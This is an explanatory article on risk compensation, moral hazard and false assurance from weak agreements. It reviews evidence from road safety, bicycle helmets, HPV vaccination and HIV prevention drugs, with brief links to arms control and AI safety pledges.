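# Risk compensation and moral hazard: how weak agreements can create false assurance

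## What false assurance is and when it raises risk

Governments and companies often respond to a danger by making promises about it, and many of these promises are weak. A weak agreement is a pledge or treaty with vague duties, no verification or no penalty for cheating, so it changes little by itself. It may still change a good deal indirectly if people believe it protects them and behave accordingly. Two theories describe how real or imagined protection alters behaviour. Risk compensation comes from the study of accidents and moral hazard from insurance, and scholars have since used both in arguments about public health, climate policy and war.

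A weak agreement leaves people worse off than no agreement only if it changes someone's behavior for the worse. If it forbids nothing important and the signatories carry on as before, they have only wasted their time. The Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, published a lecture to American diplomats on how such harm might happen in arms control. The speaker allowed that a government may choose to accept a weak deal, but warned against planning its security while "mistaking a weak system for a strong one". The speaker also insisted that whether arms control does good or harm is an empirical question that nobody can settle in advance. The same question arises for AI companies' safety pledges and for the understandings on AI that the United States and China reached in 2026.

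### Real and perceived protection

A measure creates false assurance when its perceived protection exceeds its real protection. Real protection is the share of a risk that the measure would remove if nobody changed their behaviour in response. Perceived protection is the share that people believe it removes.

Traffic researchers have worked with a similar distinction for decades. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes a model by Klebelsberg in which roads become safer when objective safety grows faster than drivers' sense of safety, and more dangerous when the sense of safety grows faster. Clearing the view at a junction, for example, can lead drivers to cross it faster, and the accident rate may go up.

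A painted pedestrian crossing is perhaps the closest road equivalent of a weak agreement, because paint can't physically stop a car. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) describes a five-year comparison of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings. Cars hit 177 pedestrians in the marked crossings and 31 in the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but cars still hit about twice as many pedestrians there relative to the number of users. The paint probably made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful, though this is an inference from the collision figures.

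Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, argues that people's sense of security comes to match reality when they have enough good and bad examples to learn from and emotion does not cloud their judgment too much. Burglaries are common, so buyers soon find out whether a burglar alarm works. But if there were no terrorist attacks before or after a country introduced an antiterrorism system, nobody can tell whether the system did anything. Agreements about war or catastrophe are mostly like the antiterrorism system, so a mistaken belief about them can last a long time. Officials may also prefer not to find out. According to the Hudson Institute lecture, President Clinton admitted that American sanctions laws gave his administration a reason to "fudge" intelligence assessments, because acknowledging that another country had passed on weapons technology would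 have disrupted diplomatic relations.

### How protection changes conduct

Risk compensation is the theory that people take more risk when they feel safer. The injury-prevention specialist James Hedlund says that we "use up" the additional safety. The extra risk-taking is called offsetting behaviour, and it can cancel some, all or more than all of a measure's benefit. Economists regard it as a reasonable response to a change in risk. Sam Peltzman based his 1975 study of American car-safety rules on the reasoning that people tend to drive faster when a safer car makes doing so less dangerous. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the concept in HIV prevention, distinguishes risk compensation from disinhibition, a loss of restraint like that of a drunk who no longer minds the danger. People who compensate are still weighing the risk as they perceive it.

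Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, gives the example of a shopkeeper with theft insurance who leaves the door unlocked while he steps into the back office. He need not feel any safer from thieves, since he takes less care because the insurer would cover the loss. *Shared losses reduce sensitivity to risk* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants tolerated more risk when they believed another party would share their losses. Concern for that party appeared to have no influence on their choices.

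Lin points out that moral hazard requires two parties with somewhat different interests, and that it rests on assumptions that may not hold: that people respond rationally to incentives, that they control how much care they take, and that money can make up for the loss. Adolph, in *Misapplying moral hazard*, uses the last assumption to argue that seat belts are a bad example of moral hazard, because drivers cannot pass a broken neck on to an insurance company.

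Writers often conflate risk compensation and moral hazard. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes a complaint from 1885 that "moral hazard" was more a jumble of ideas than a definite one. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A government that trusts an ineffective treaty and runs down its defences is making a mistake that harms itself, and better information might correct it. When the losses from a risk fall on outsiders, a government can be well informed and still take it, so the remedy is to make it bear more of the loss.

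A weak agreement might also do damage in other ways. Reduced vigilance means that people watch or prepare less because an agreement exists. This is the central concern in the old debate over whether arms control lulls governments and publics. Crowding out happens when a weak measure lowers demand for a stronger one. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* uses "crowding out" for the worry that talk of cooling the planet artificially will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and calls "moral hazard" a misnomer for it. Emboldenment is the possibility that an agreement makes risky acts seem safer or more legitimate, particularly acts it doesn't cover.

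### The arithmetic

Suppose a measure removes a share *d* of the risk in each act, and people respond by acting more riskily by a share *b*. Risk then becomes

(1 − *d*)(1 + *b*)

times its old level. Kahn, Marseille and Auvert (2006), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in a South African Setting*, used this formula to allow for the chance that circumcised men would take more sexual risks. A trial had found that circumcision cut infections by 60 per cent, which leaves a relative risk of 0.4. If risky behaviour then rose by 20 per cent, the result would be 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, and a little over half of the original risk would still be gone.

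The measure stops helping when the product (1 − *d*)(1 + *b*) reaches 1, so the break-even point is *b* = *d*/(1 − *d*).

As a hypothetical example, two measures might inspire the same confidence, so that people act 15 per cent more riskily under either. The first gives strong protection, *d* = 40 per cent, and risk falls to 0.6 × 1.15 = 0.69 of its old level. The second is weak, with *d* = 5 per cent, and risk rises to 0.95 × 1.15 = 1.09 times its old level. The same change in behaviour reduces the strong measure's benefit but makes the weak one a net harm.

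| Real protection (*d*) | Extra risk-taking that cancels it | Risk if people act 15% more riskily (old level = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.09 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.92 |
| 40% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 150% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 400% | 0.23 |

The middle column rises steeply, and a more elaborate model shows the same pattern. Ioannidis (2021), in *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation*, calculated that where infection is uncommon, a 1.25-fold increase in exposure would cancel the benefit of a vaccine with 20 per cent efficacy, but it would take about a fivefold increase to cancel that of a vaccine with 80 per cent efficacy. The model also shows that multiplying the two terms, as the simple formula does, overstates the damage when harm is already very likely, because extra exposure cannot raise the probability much further.

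Weak measures are the most likely to backfire because *d* depends on the measure itself, while *b* depends on how much protection people think it gives. That perception may owe more to a signing ceremony than to the text. A weak agreement should be harmless if everybody knows it is weak, because nobody relies on it, but it can raise risk when people treat it like a strong one.

Suppose people believe that a measure removes a share *p* of the risk, and they take on extra risk until the danger they feel is back at its old level. (This is roughly the prediction of Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, which Vrolix describes as controversial.) Then (1 − *p*)(1 + *b*) = 1, and the true risk is (1 − *d*)/(1 − *p*) times its old level. That is above 1 exactly when *p* exceeds *d*, so any false assurance raises risk for people who compensate fully. People who compensate only in part can overestimate the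 protection by more before their risk rises. In the 5 per cent case above, full compensators would add the extra 15 per cent of risk-taking if they thought the measure removed 13 per cent of the risk. People who believed it removed 40 per cent would add the same amount if they took on less than a quarter of the extra risk that full compensation would involve.

Simulations of HIV prevention show that extra risk-taking can increase infections when it includes people with weak protection. Many men in Papua New Guinea have a partial cut of the foreskin, and *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* puts the average efficacy of one common kind, a lengthwise cut, at only 20 per cent. In the model, a programme of full circumcision would avert 11,200 infections over twenty years. If condom use then fell by 10 per cent among all men with any foreskin cut, including those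 the programme had never treated, there would instead be 4,120 additional infections. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* models preventive drugs for men who have sex with men in the United States. Extra risk-taking by men who took the drugs reliably did no net harm, but when men who took them poorly did the same, infections eventually rose above their level in the scenario without risk compensation.

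Vrolix also summarises four conditions that Hedlund thought necessary for compensation. People must notice the measure, it must affect them, they must have some motive to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so. With enough publicity, a weak agreement can easily meet the first condition. It nearly always meets the last, because it barely restricts what its members do. Whether it affects people and whether they have a motive to change will vary from case to case.

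Taking more risk does not always leave people worse off, however. A driver who judges his new brakes correctly and uses them to get home sooner has traded some safety for time, and may be happy with that. Reynolds makes a related point about climate policy in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard*, arguing that cutting emissions less because another remedy is available could still leave people and the environment better off on balance. False assurance undermines this defence, because a driver who overrates his brakes takes more risk than he realises. He also exposes pedestrians to that risk without their agreement.

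### What a claim of false assurance has to prove

The argument is easy to make and rather hard to establish, because it is a chain. Anyone who claims that a weak agreement raised risk through false assurance must prove three links:

1. The agreement raised confidence beyond what it warranted.
2. That confidence changed conduct.
3. The change in conduct outweighed the protection.

These links are the standard for judging the evidence that follows, from roads and insurance to treaties and AI. Few studies examine all of them. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, came close with a field test of child-resistant cigarette lighters on 200 people. The new design made people think the lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the safety, so the first link was doubtful. The researchers then estimated how perceived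 risk affects precautions, and concluded that the design would prevent far more fire injuries than any loss of care would cause, so the third link did not hold.

Safety caps on medicines and household products appear to have done worse. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi found no downward shift in poisonings from products with the caps, apparently in part because parents left the caps off. Poisonings from related products without caps rose. He called this a lulling effect. In arms control, the term means a fall in a government's or the public's vigilance or defence effort because an agreement exists. The rise in poisonings from uncapped products matters because the formula above covers only the risk that a measure addresses, while misplaced confidence may spread to other risks. Viscusi conceded that he could not separate the effect of the rule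 from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

The second link is also easy to misjudge, because people who adopt a precaution often differ from those who do not. Ioannidis notes that adopters may already be more health-conscious. This selection effect can hide offsetting behaviour or mimic it. Behaviour can also shift towards caution. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* suggests that fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen, in which case *b* would be negative.

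Proof that conduct changed does not establish the third link, that the change outweighs the protection. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a field experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that people stood closer together when a mask was worn. The researchers assumed that a mask only halves the risk of contagion and that people stand 15 centimetres closer because of it, and still concluded that the reduced distance offset at most part of the mask's protection. They could calculate this because distance is measurable and there are reasonable estimates of how contagion falls with it. No comparable measurements or estimates exist for the chance of war with and without a given treaty, so in arms control the third link usually rests on argument and historical comparison.

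## Offsetting behaviour in road safety

Researchers have argued about offsetting behaviour on the roads for half a century, and they have far better data than anyone who studies treaties. The argument began with American federal rules that, from the mid-1960s, required carmakers to fit several kinds of safety equipment. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices.

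Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, could not find that saving in the accident statistics. The result he put forward most confidently in 1975 was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). The claim soon reached readers outside economics. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) mentions a Business Week article largely about his work.

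### The price of speed

Peltzman's explanation was that drivers had offset much of the extra safety by driving less carefully. In *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, Keeler (1993) credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with the first version of this idea, in 1970, and Peltzman with the fuller one.

The model assumes a driver who wants to arrive quickly and avoid injury. He speeds up until the expected injury from going slightly faster would cancel out the benefit of the time saved. If his car protects him better, a crash at any given speed hurts him less, so he drives faster until the added risk and the time saved balance again. Peltzman used the term "driving intensity" to cover speed as well as other risky driving, such as following too closely and taking chances at junctions.

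Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, write the choice as an equation. Leaving aside the price of the safety device, the driver picks the speed *s* that maximises

*Y* + *V*(*s*) − *P*(*s*) × *L*(*s*)

where *Y* is his income, *V*(*s*) is the value to him of travelling at that speed, *P*(*s*) is the probability of an accident that injures someone and *L*(*s*) is what the injury costs him. An air bag shrinks the last term at every speed. The theory does not settle how far he will then speed up. As Winston and colleagues point out, he could take the whole benefit as safety, take it all as speed, or split it. He could even end up less safe than he was before.

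A made-up example gives some idea of how large the offset could be. Suppose a driver has a trip of fixed length and cares only about lost time and his own injuries, and suppose his risk of injury rises with the fourth power of his speed, *s*. His time cost is proportional to 1/*s*, and his injury cost to (1 − *d*)*s*⁴, where *d* is the share of injuries that a safety device prevents at a given speed. The total is smallest when *s* is proportional to (1 − *d*)^(−1/5). If *d* is 20 per cent, he drives about 4.6 per cent faster. His risk is then 0.8 × 1.046⁴, or about 0.96, of its old level, so it falls by about 4 per cent instead of 20. The device does not protect pedestrians, so if their risk also rises with the fourth power of speed, it goes up by about 20 per cent.

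Real drivers may not calculate as perfectly as this one. In a book chapter on user responses, hosted by Science Serving Society, the traffic researcher Leonard Evans finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver early on a Saturday morning speeding up to get home at 1:42 rather than 1:45. He also mentions an August survey in Kuwait in which 30 per cent of car occupants were riding around in air-conditioned cars just to keep cool.

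### Peltzman's evidence and his critics

Peltzman related national death figures to economic, demographic and other factors to see whether regulation had made any further difference. He found that, as the model predicts, regulation had saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents.

However, the claim that regulation had no effect is different from the claim that drivers cancelled its benefit. Peltzman also argued that buyers would have demanded some of the safer equipment without any law. If so, the law deserves less credit for that equipment, however people drive. His monograph later that year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more cautious about drivers, describing the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

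Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that Peltzman had combined death rates that should have been kept separate and had used poor proxies for some variables. When Robertson accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the proxies he thought were distorting the results, the model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on a richer data set and found little or no evidence of an offset.

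Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, took a middle position that has held up rather well. They also used time series and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. They thought the important question for policy was how much offsetting occurs, rather than whether it occurs.

Similar data could give such different answers because both sides had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. With one country and one set of rules, that estimate depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes. Semmens and Kresich (1987), in *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, show that American deaths per mile driven had been falling by about 3 per cent a year since 1925, from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles to around 3. They suspected that the decline would have happened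 without any safety laws, which is as much of a problem for Peltzman as for the regulators.

### Seat-belt laws

Laws that make people wear seat belts offer a better test, because they change behaviour on a known date. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are especially informative because a driver's belt can't protect them. If more of them die after a law takes effect, drivers may have become less careful.

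Semmens and Kresich report an analysis by Harvey and Durbin of road deaths in Britain, in which deaths among drivers fell by 18 per cent after the seat-belt law, and deaths among front-seat passengers by 25 per cent. Over the same period deaths rose by 27 per cent among back-seat passengers, 8 per cent among pedestrians and 13 per cent among cyclists. John Adams, of University College London, argued that the law had put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. This is possible, but if careless driving were the only cause, one might expect deaths in the three groups to have risen by more similar percentages. The analysis is also a single before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the American time series.

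American states passed seat belt laws at different times, so researchers can compare states as well as years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, including surveys of how many people actually wore belts. Laws with primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Laws with secondary enforcement, which applies only when police have stopped the driver for something else, raised it by about 11 points.

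Cohen and Einav's results also show how a researcher can find an offset that isn't there. In a simple comparison, places with more belt use had more deaths both among car occupants and among people outside cars, probably because people buckle up where driving is dangerous. Once they allowed for lasting differences between states, more belt use was associated with fewer occupant deaths. They then used seat-belt laws to isolate changes in belt use unrelated to local danger, and found no significant effect on deaths outside the car. Garbacz, whose 1985 paper had found almost no offset, was among those who later accepted the theory because of a positive link between belt use and deaths. Cohen and Einav think he was probably misled in this way.

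Cohen and Einav found one result that did not fit the rest and that they could not explain. In one version of their analysis, primary enforcement laws were associated with roughly 9 per cent more deaths among people outside cars. The association disappeared when they used death rates instead of their logarithms.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer occupant deaths, and in the main results deaths outside the car did not rise. But there were again exceptions. When they gave populous states more weight, switching from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of four versions. A small offset therefore remains possible,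 but these results do not suggest that it comes close to cancelling the benefit.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, contrast crash tests and police-report studies, which credit seat belts with preventing 40 to 60 per cent of deaths, with state-level studies, which find reductions of around 10 per cent. Much of the gap arises because the higher figures describe the effect on a person who starts wearing a belt, while a state law persuades only some people to start, though Maheshri and Winston regard the gap as a sign that the higher figures ignore drivers' behaviour. If belts prevent 45 per cent of deaths and a law raises use from 30 to 52 per cent, occupant deaths should fall by about 11 per cent even if driving does not change.

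The observed fall of 5 to 9 per cent is still smaller than 11 per cent. Offsetting behaviour might explain the difference, but so might who complies with the law. Cohen and Einav cite evidence that cautious people are more likely to comply with belt laws, and cautious people have fewer serious crashes in which a belt could save a life.

### Air bags and antilock brakes

Winston and colleagues surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched each one to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an air bag and 270 to one with antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Because laboratory tests had shown that both should help, Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker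 trips.

That inference rests on very few injuries. The sample contained 614 accidents with only property damage, but just 16 with an evident injury or worse. Air bags cut the chance of such an injury by an estimated 20 per cent, with a standard error of 25 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 70 per cent to a rise of nearly 30. Winston and colleagues see a considerable offset because they compare the 20 per cent with an official engineering prediction of up to 40. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they say the engineers expected early air bags to reduce injuries by 20 per cent and deaths by up to 40. Compared with that prediction for injuries, the estimate shows no offset. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out either partial or complete offsetting, and they did not observe driving speeds.

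A 1980s trial with Munich taxi drivers is more convincing. Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm, whose work Evans describes, randomly assigned drivers cabs with or without antilock brakes. One forecast at the time was that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. In the trial, some types of crash became less common and others more common, but the total did not change. Drivers with the new brakes seemed to take less care on snow and ice than the brakes justified. The extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concludes that the brakes still brought some benefit, but less than the engineers expected.

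Two experiments on vehicle handling found a partial offset more directly. Evans and Herman asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety margin compared with a restricted setting, but they used up about three-quarters of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. In Sweden, Rumar and colleagues secretly measured speeds on a bend and found that drivers with studded tyres took it faster than drivers without studs, but still had more margin against skidding.

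### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from using data at different levels of aggregation. State and national totals include every driver and pedestrian, but they can't show which drivers changed their habits. Data on individuals can in principle, but serious injuries are so rare that a survey of a thousand people will include only a handful. Police reports cover many injuries but omit everyone who avoided a crash. Maheshri and Winston are right to object to this omission, because a device that led people to crash more often could still look very effective in a study that included only people who had crashed.

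People also choose their own cars. Winston and colleagues found that careful drivers were more likely to buy air bags and antilock brakes, which could make the devices look more effective than they are. German insurers, however, found that cars with antilock brakes had more crashes than similar cars without them, possibly because riskier drivers had bought the cars with the brakes. Selection can therefore bias the results in either direction. The main reason to trust the Munich trial is that its drivers did not choose their cars. Studies of state belt laws have a weaker version of this advantage. Cohen and Einav argue that the date of a law depended mostly on legislative timetables and local politics, and they found no sign that death rates influenced it.

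The type of device probably matters most. Belts and air bags do nothing until a crash begins, whereas better brakes change how the car behaves every time the driver slows down. Evans argues that drivers respond far more to the likelihood of harm than to its severity, and that a $20 fine does more to control speed than the link between speed and death. He would expect people to drive very carefully in a car packed with dynamite, but only because death would then be a real prospect.

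Studies differ on whether wearing a seat belt makes people drive less carefully. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes an experiment in which drivers went faster, followed more closely and braked later when belted than when unbelted. Evans cites a test-track study that found no systematic change in speed when drivers put their belts on or took them off. An effect that appears in a short experiment might also fade once wearing a belt becomes routine.

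### A common scale

Evans proposed a way to put all these results on one scale. If engineers expect a measure to reduce harm by some percentage provided nobody changes their behaviour, then

actual change = (1 + *f*) × engineering change

where *f* is a feedback parameter that captures how people respond. The table applies it to a measure that should cut deaths by 20 per cent. Evans thought the data too uncertain for exact values in most cases, so the examples show only the region in which he placed each measure.

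| *f* | Actual change in deaths | Meaning | Evans's examples from this region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% fewer | No net response | Compulsory seat belts |
| −0.5 | 10% fewer | Half the benefit lost | Antilock brakes, studded tyres |
| −1 | None | Complete offset | Driver education, vehicle inspection, traffic signals |
| −1.5 | 10% more | Net loss | Painted crossings, Israel's blinking green light |

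The value of *f* can also be positive, if a measure makes people more careful. Evans put *f* between −0.1 and 0.2 for seat belts. In the crossing experiment, drivers used up 0.37 of an extra 0.50 seconds, which corresponds to an *f* of about −0.74 if one treats the time margin as the measure of safety.

The parameter describes an outcome without explaining its cause. Semmens and Kresich report a study of junctions in Milwaukee that had 520 accidents in the three years before traffic lights were installed and 522 in the three years after. Right-angle collisions fell by 34 per cent, while rear-end, head-on and bicycle collisions rose by 37 to 41 per cent. This apparently complete offset could have occurred without anyone feeling safer or taking more risks, because lights make cars stop and stopped cars are easier to hit from behind.

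*f* is also not a fixed feature of human nature. In terms of the net-risk formula, it equals −*b*(1 − *d*)/*d*, so if people act 15 per cent more riskily, *f* is about −0.2 for a measure that removes 40 per cent of the risk and −2.9 for one that removes 5 per cent. Evans's equation cannot express any harm from a measure with no engineering effect, because any multiple of zero is zero. Yet a painted line that protects nobody can do harm if it encourages people to step into the road.

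### Risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk and adjust their driving to maintain it, so a safer car or road makes no lasting difference. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* compares the mechanism to a thermostat. On Evans's scale, Wilde's theory predicts that *f* equals −1 for every measure that does not change the target.

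The long-run road death rate in the United States is weak evidence for Wilde's theory that drivers keep to a target level of risk. According to Semmens and Kresich, 19 in every 100,000 Americans died on the roads in 1985, the same rate as in 1925, despite sixty years of better cars and roads. But Americans drove far more in 1985, and each mile was about six times safer. Safer travel may have encouraged some of the extra driving, though rising incomes surely did too. Also, Wilde's target, as Evans describes it, was for risk per hour on the road, not per head of population.

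Evans thought the theory plainly wrong. Some rural American roads had more than nine times as many deaths per mile as urban interstates, and the national rate was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. No plausible conversion from miles to hours would remove such differences. Drivers also face far more danger at junctions than between them and can do little to even it out, much as a pilot can't make landing as safe as cruising. In many of the 24 comparisons Evans catalogued, including those for seat belts, *f* is clearly not −1.

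A weaker version of the theory is harder to refute. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* treats homeostasis as a claim about perceived risk, which need not be connected to the actual chance of harm. Evans concedes that a belted driver on a modern motorway might feel about as safe as a driver on a country road in 1920. If so, people could be keeping their sense of safety constant while their actual risk varies enormously. That may be true, but this version of the theory no longer predicts that safety measures fail.

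### When drivers compensate

Hedlund gave a lecture on the dispute at an injury-prevention conference in New Delhi, and the four conditions he set out for offsetting behaviour are more useful than a single law for all drivers. One is that the measure must be noticeable. Drivers can't see the side-guard beams inside car doors, for example, and Evans knew of no invisible safety change that had produced a measurable response. Another is that the measure must affect the person. A padded dashboard is visible but makes no difference to how the car drives, while antilock brakes change what happens when the driver presses the pedal.

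The remaining conditions concern the driver's situation. He needs a motive to take more risk. A taxi driver who earns more by finishing a trip sooner has one, unlike the people cooling off in Kuwait. He also needs the freedom to act on that motive, which heavy traffic or strict speed enforcement can take away. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, agrees that a motive is not enough if drivers cannot adapt.

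The Munich taxis met all four conditions. Seat belts easily meet the first but only partly meet the second, because a belt does not change how the car handles. The conditions also make it hard to explain Peltzman's original result by driver behaviour alone. Drivers would hardly have thought about several of the devices that the government required in the 1960s, such as the collapsing steering column and the tougher windscreen, until they hit something. It is difficult to see how they could have fully compensated for them.

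People can respond to danger as well as to protection. Deaths dropped substantially when Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, although the authorities had expected a temporary rise in accidents. Presumably everybody could see the danger and took more care.

The road evidence supports a partial offset in some settings, chiefly where a device gives drivers more control and they have a use for it. It does not support a general rule that safety measures cancel themselves out, and cases where a measure left people worse off are rare. The best documented case is painted crossings. Another is the blinking green light in Israel, which flashed for the last two or three seconds of the green phase to warn drivers that yellow was coming. Hakkert and Mahalel concluded that it increased crashes. Evans suspects that drivers used the warning to try to get through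 before the red, and that some who first decided to go then changed their minds and braked, so the car behind hit them. The paint and the blinking light gave people information but no physical protection, and people seem to have relied on that information too much or used it for something other than safety.

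## Offsetting behaviour in health and flood protection

A driver can feel that his brakes are better the first time he presses the pedal, but a girl who gets a vaccine or a family that buys a house behind a levee has to rely on others to know how well the protection works. The same is true of a citizen whose government has signed a treaty. If people readily take more risk under protection they can't judge for themselves, research on health and floods should show it, and it does in some fields but not in others.

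### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) found little support for the argument, often made by opponents of helmet laws, that cyclists who feel safer ride more dangerously. A search of five research databases found 23 studies with data on the question. Eighteen gave the argument no support, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than people without helmets.

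Both studies supporting offsetting behaviour around bicycle helmets came from the same British laboratory. In the first, the psychologist Ian Walker rode a bicycle with and without a helmet, and drivers left him less room when he wore it. Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed his data and found that the effect disappeared when they looked at whether cars passed within a metre. In the second study, Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had 80 adults inflate a balloon on a computer screen while wearing an eye tracker fixed to either a helmet or a baseball cap. People in helmets took more risks, although the helmet gave no protection in this task. If that result is right, feeling protected against one risk can lead people to take unrelated ones. But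 it comes from one laboratory experiment, and the experimenters knew who was wearing a helmet.

Most of the eighteen negative studies also have a weakness, because they compared people who wear helmets with people who don't. In San Francisco, 37 per cent of helmeted cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles were at fault, against 55 per cent of those without helmets. Cautious people probably buy more helmets, and this selection effect could hide a modest amount of offsetting.

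Only three studies, all Norwegian, measured how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet, and they had 35, 27 and 31 participants. In the first two, regular wearers rode more slowly without their helmets, while people who seldom wore one rode at the same speed either way. The Norwegian researchers took this as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted it as evidence against, because the theory predicts that people ride faster when they put on a helmet, and those who seldom wore one did not. That seems a little strict, because regular wearers might have sped up years earlier, as they got used to the helmet. The third study gave occasional wearers up to two hours to get used to a helmet and still found no significant change in speed, though two hours is a short time to form a habit.

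A larger trial in Bordeaux did find that men rode faster with a helmet, at 19.2 km/h compared with 16.8 km/h without one. Women's speeds were nearly the same with or without one. In *Risk Compensation* (2012), Messiah, Constant and colleagues analysed 2,621 video recordings of the trial's 587 cyclists. They thought the difference among men was too small to cancel the benefit of a helmet. The men also chose when to wear one, so they may have put it on when they planned to ride fast.

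### Vaccines and HIV drugs

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes most cervical cancer. When governments began offering girls a vaccine, some parents worried that it would encourage them to have sex earlier or with less care. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates* (Henschke, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 225 studies covering more than 132 million people. Girls who had the vaccine by the age of 16 were 80 per cent less likely to develop cervical cancer.

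Six of the studies used other sexually transmitted infections to measure changes in sexual activity. Three followed 1,968 women over time, two compared 209,586 women at a single point in time, and one compared infection rates among 260,493 women before and after the vaccine was introduced. None found an increase, and Henschke and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. Infections are an indirect measure, however, and would miss girls who had more sex but took more precautions.

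*Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* surveyed 2,989 girls aged 16 and 17, about half of whom stayed in the study for the full two years. Girls vaccinated against HPV had 19 per cent higher odds of being sexually active than unvaccinated girls, and this gap widened slightly over time. They were also less likely to use condoms with a steady partner, but had slightly fewer partners overall. The vaccinated girls lived in more urban areas, drank more and used more contraception, so the two groups may well have differed before the vaccine was offered.

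Researchers in Ontario compared girls who reached grade 8 just before the province began giving that grade the HPV vaccine with girls who reached it just after, so a girl's year of birth largely determined whether she was offered the vaccine. According to McGill University's *HPV vaccine does not appear to increase risky sexual behaviour* (2014), this was the largest study of the question at the time, and a smaller American study had similar results.

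Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug treatment that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study, puts its effectiveness above 99 per cent. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* contrasts two earlier reviews of whether PrEP is linked to riskier sex. One covered 18 studies, mostly randomised trials, and found no link. The other covered 16 open-label studies, in which participants knew they were taking the real drug, and most found more sex without condoms.

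The contrast between placebo trials and open-label studies is about as close as the health literature comes to isolating the effect of perceived protection. People in a placebo trial can't rely on their pill because it may contain no drug, whereas people in an open-label study know they are getting the drug. The comparison is imperfect because the open-label review covered only men who have sex with men, while the other review also included women, couples and people who inject drugs. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* itself found no risk compensation in the group it studied.

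*Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) combined 17 open-label studies of men who have sex with men and found more condomless sex and more diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections. Only seven of the studies measured both outcomes, according to aidsmap's *Gay men get less HIV but more STIs after starting PrEP*.

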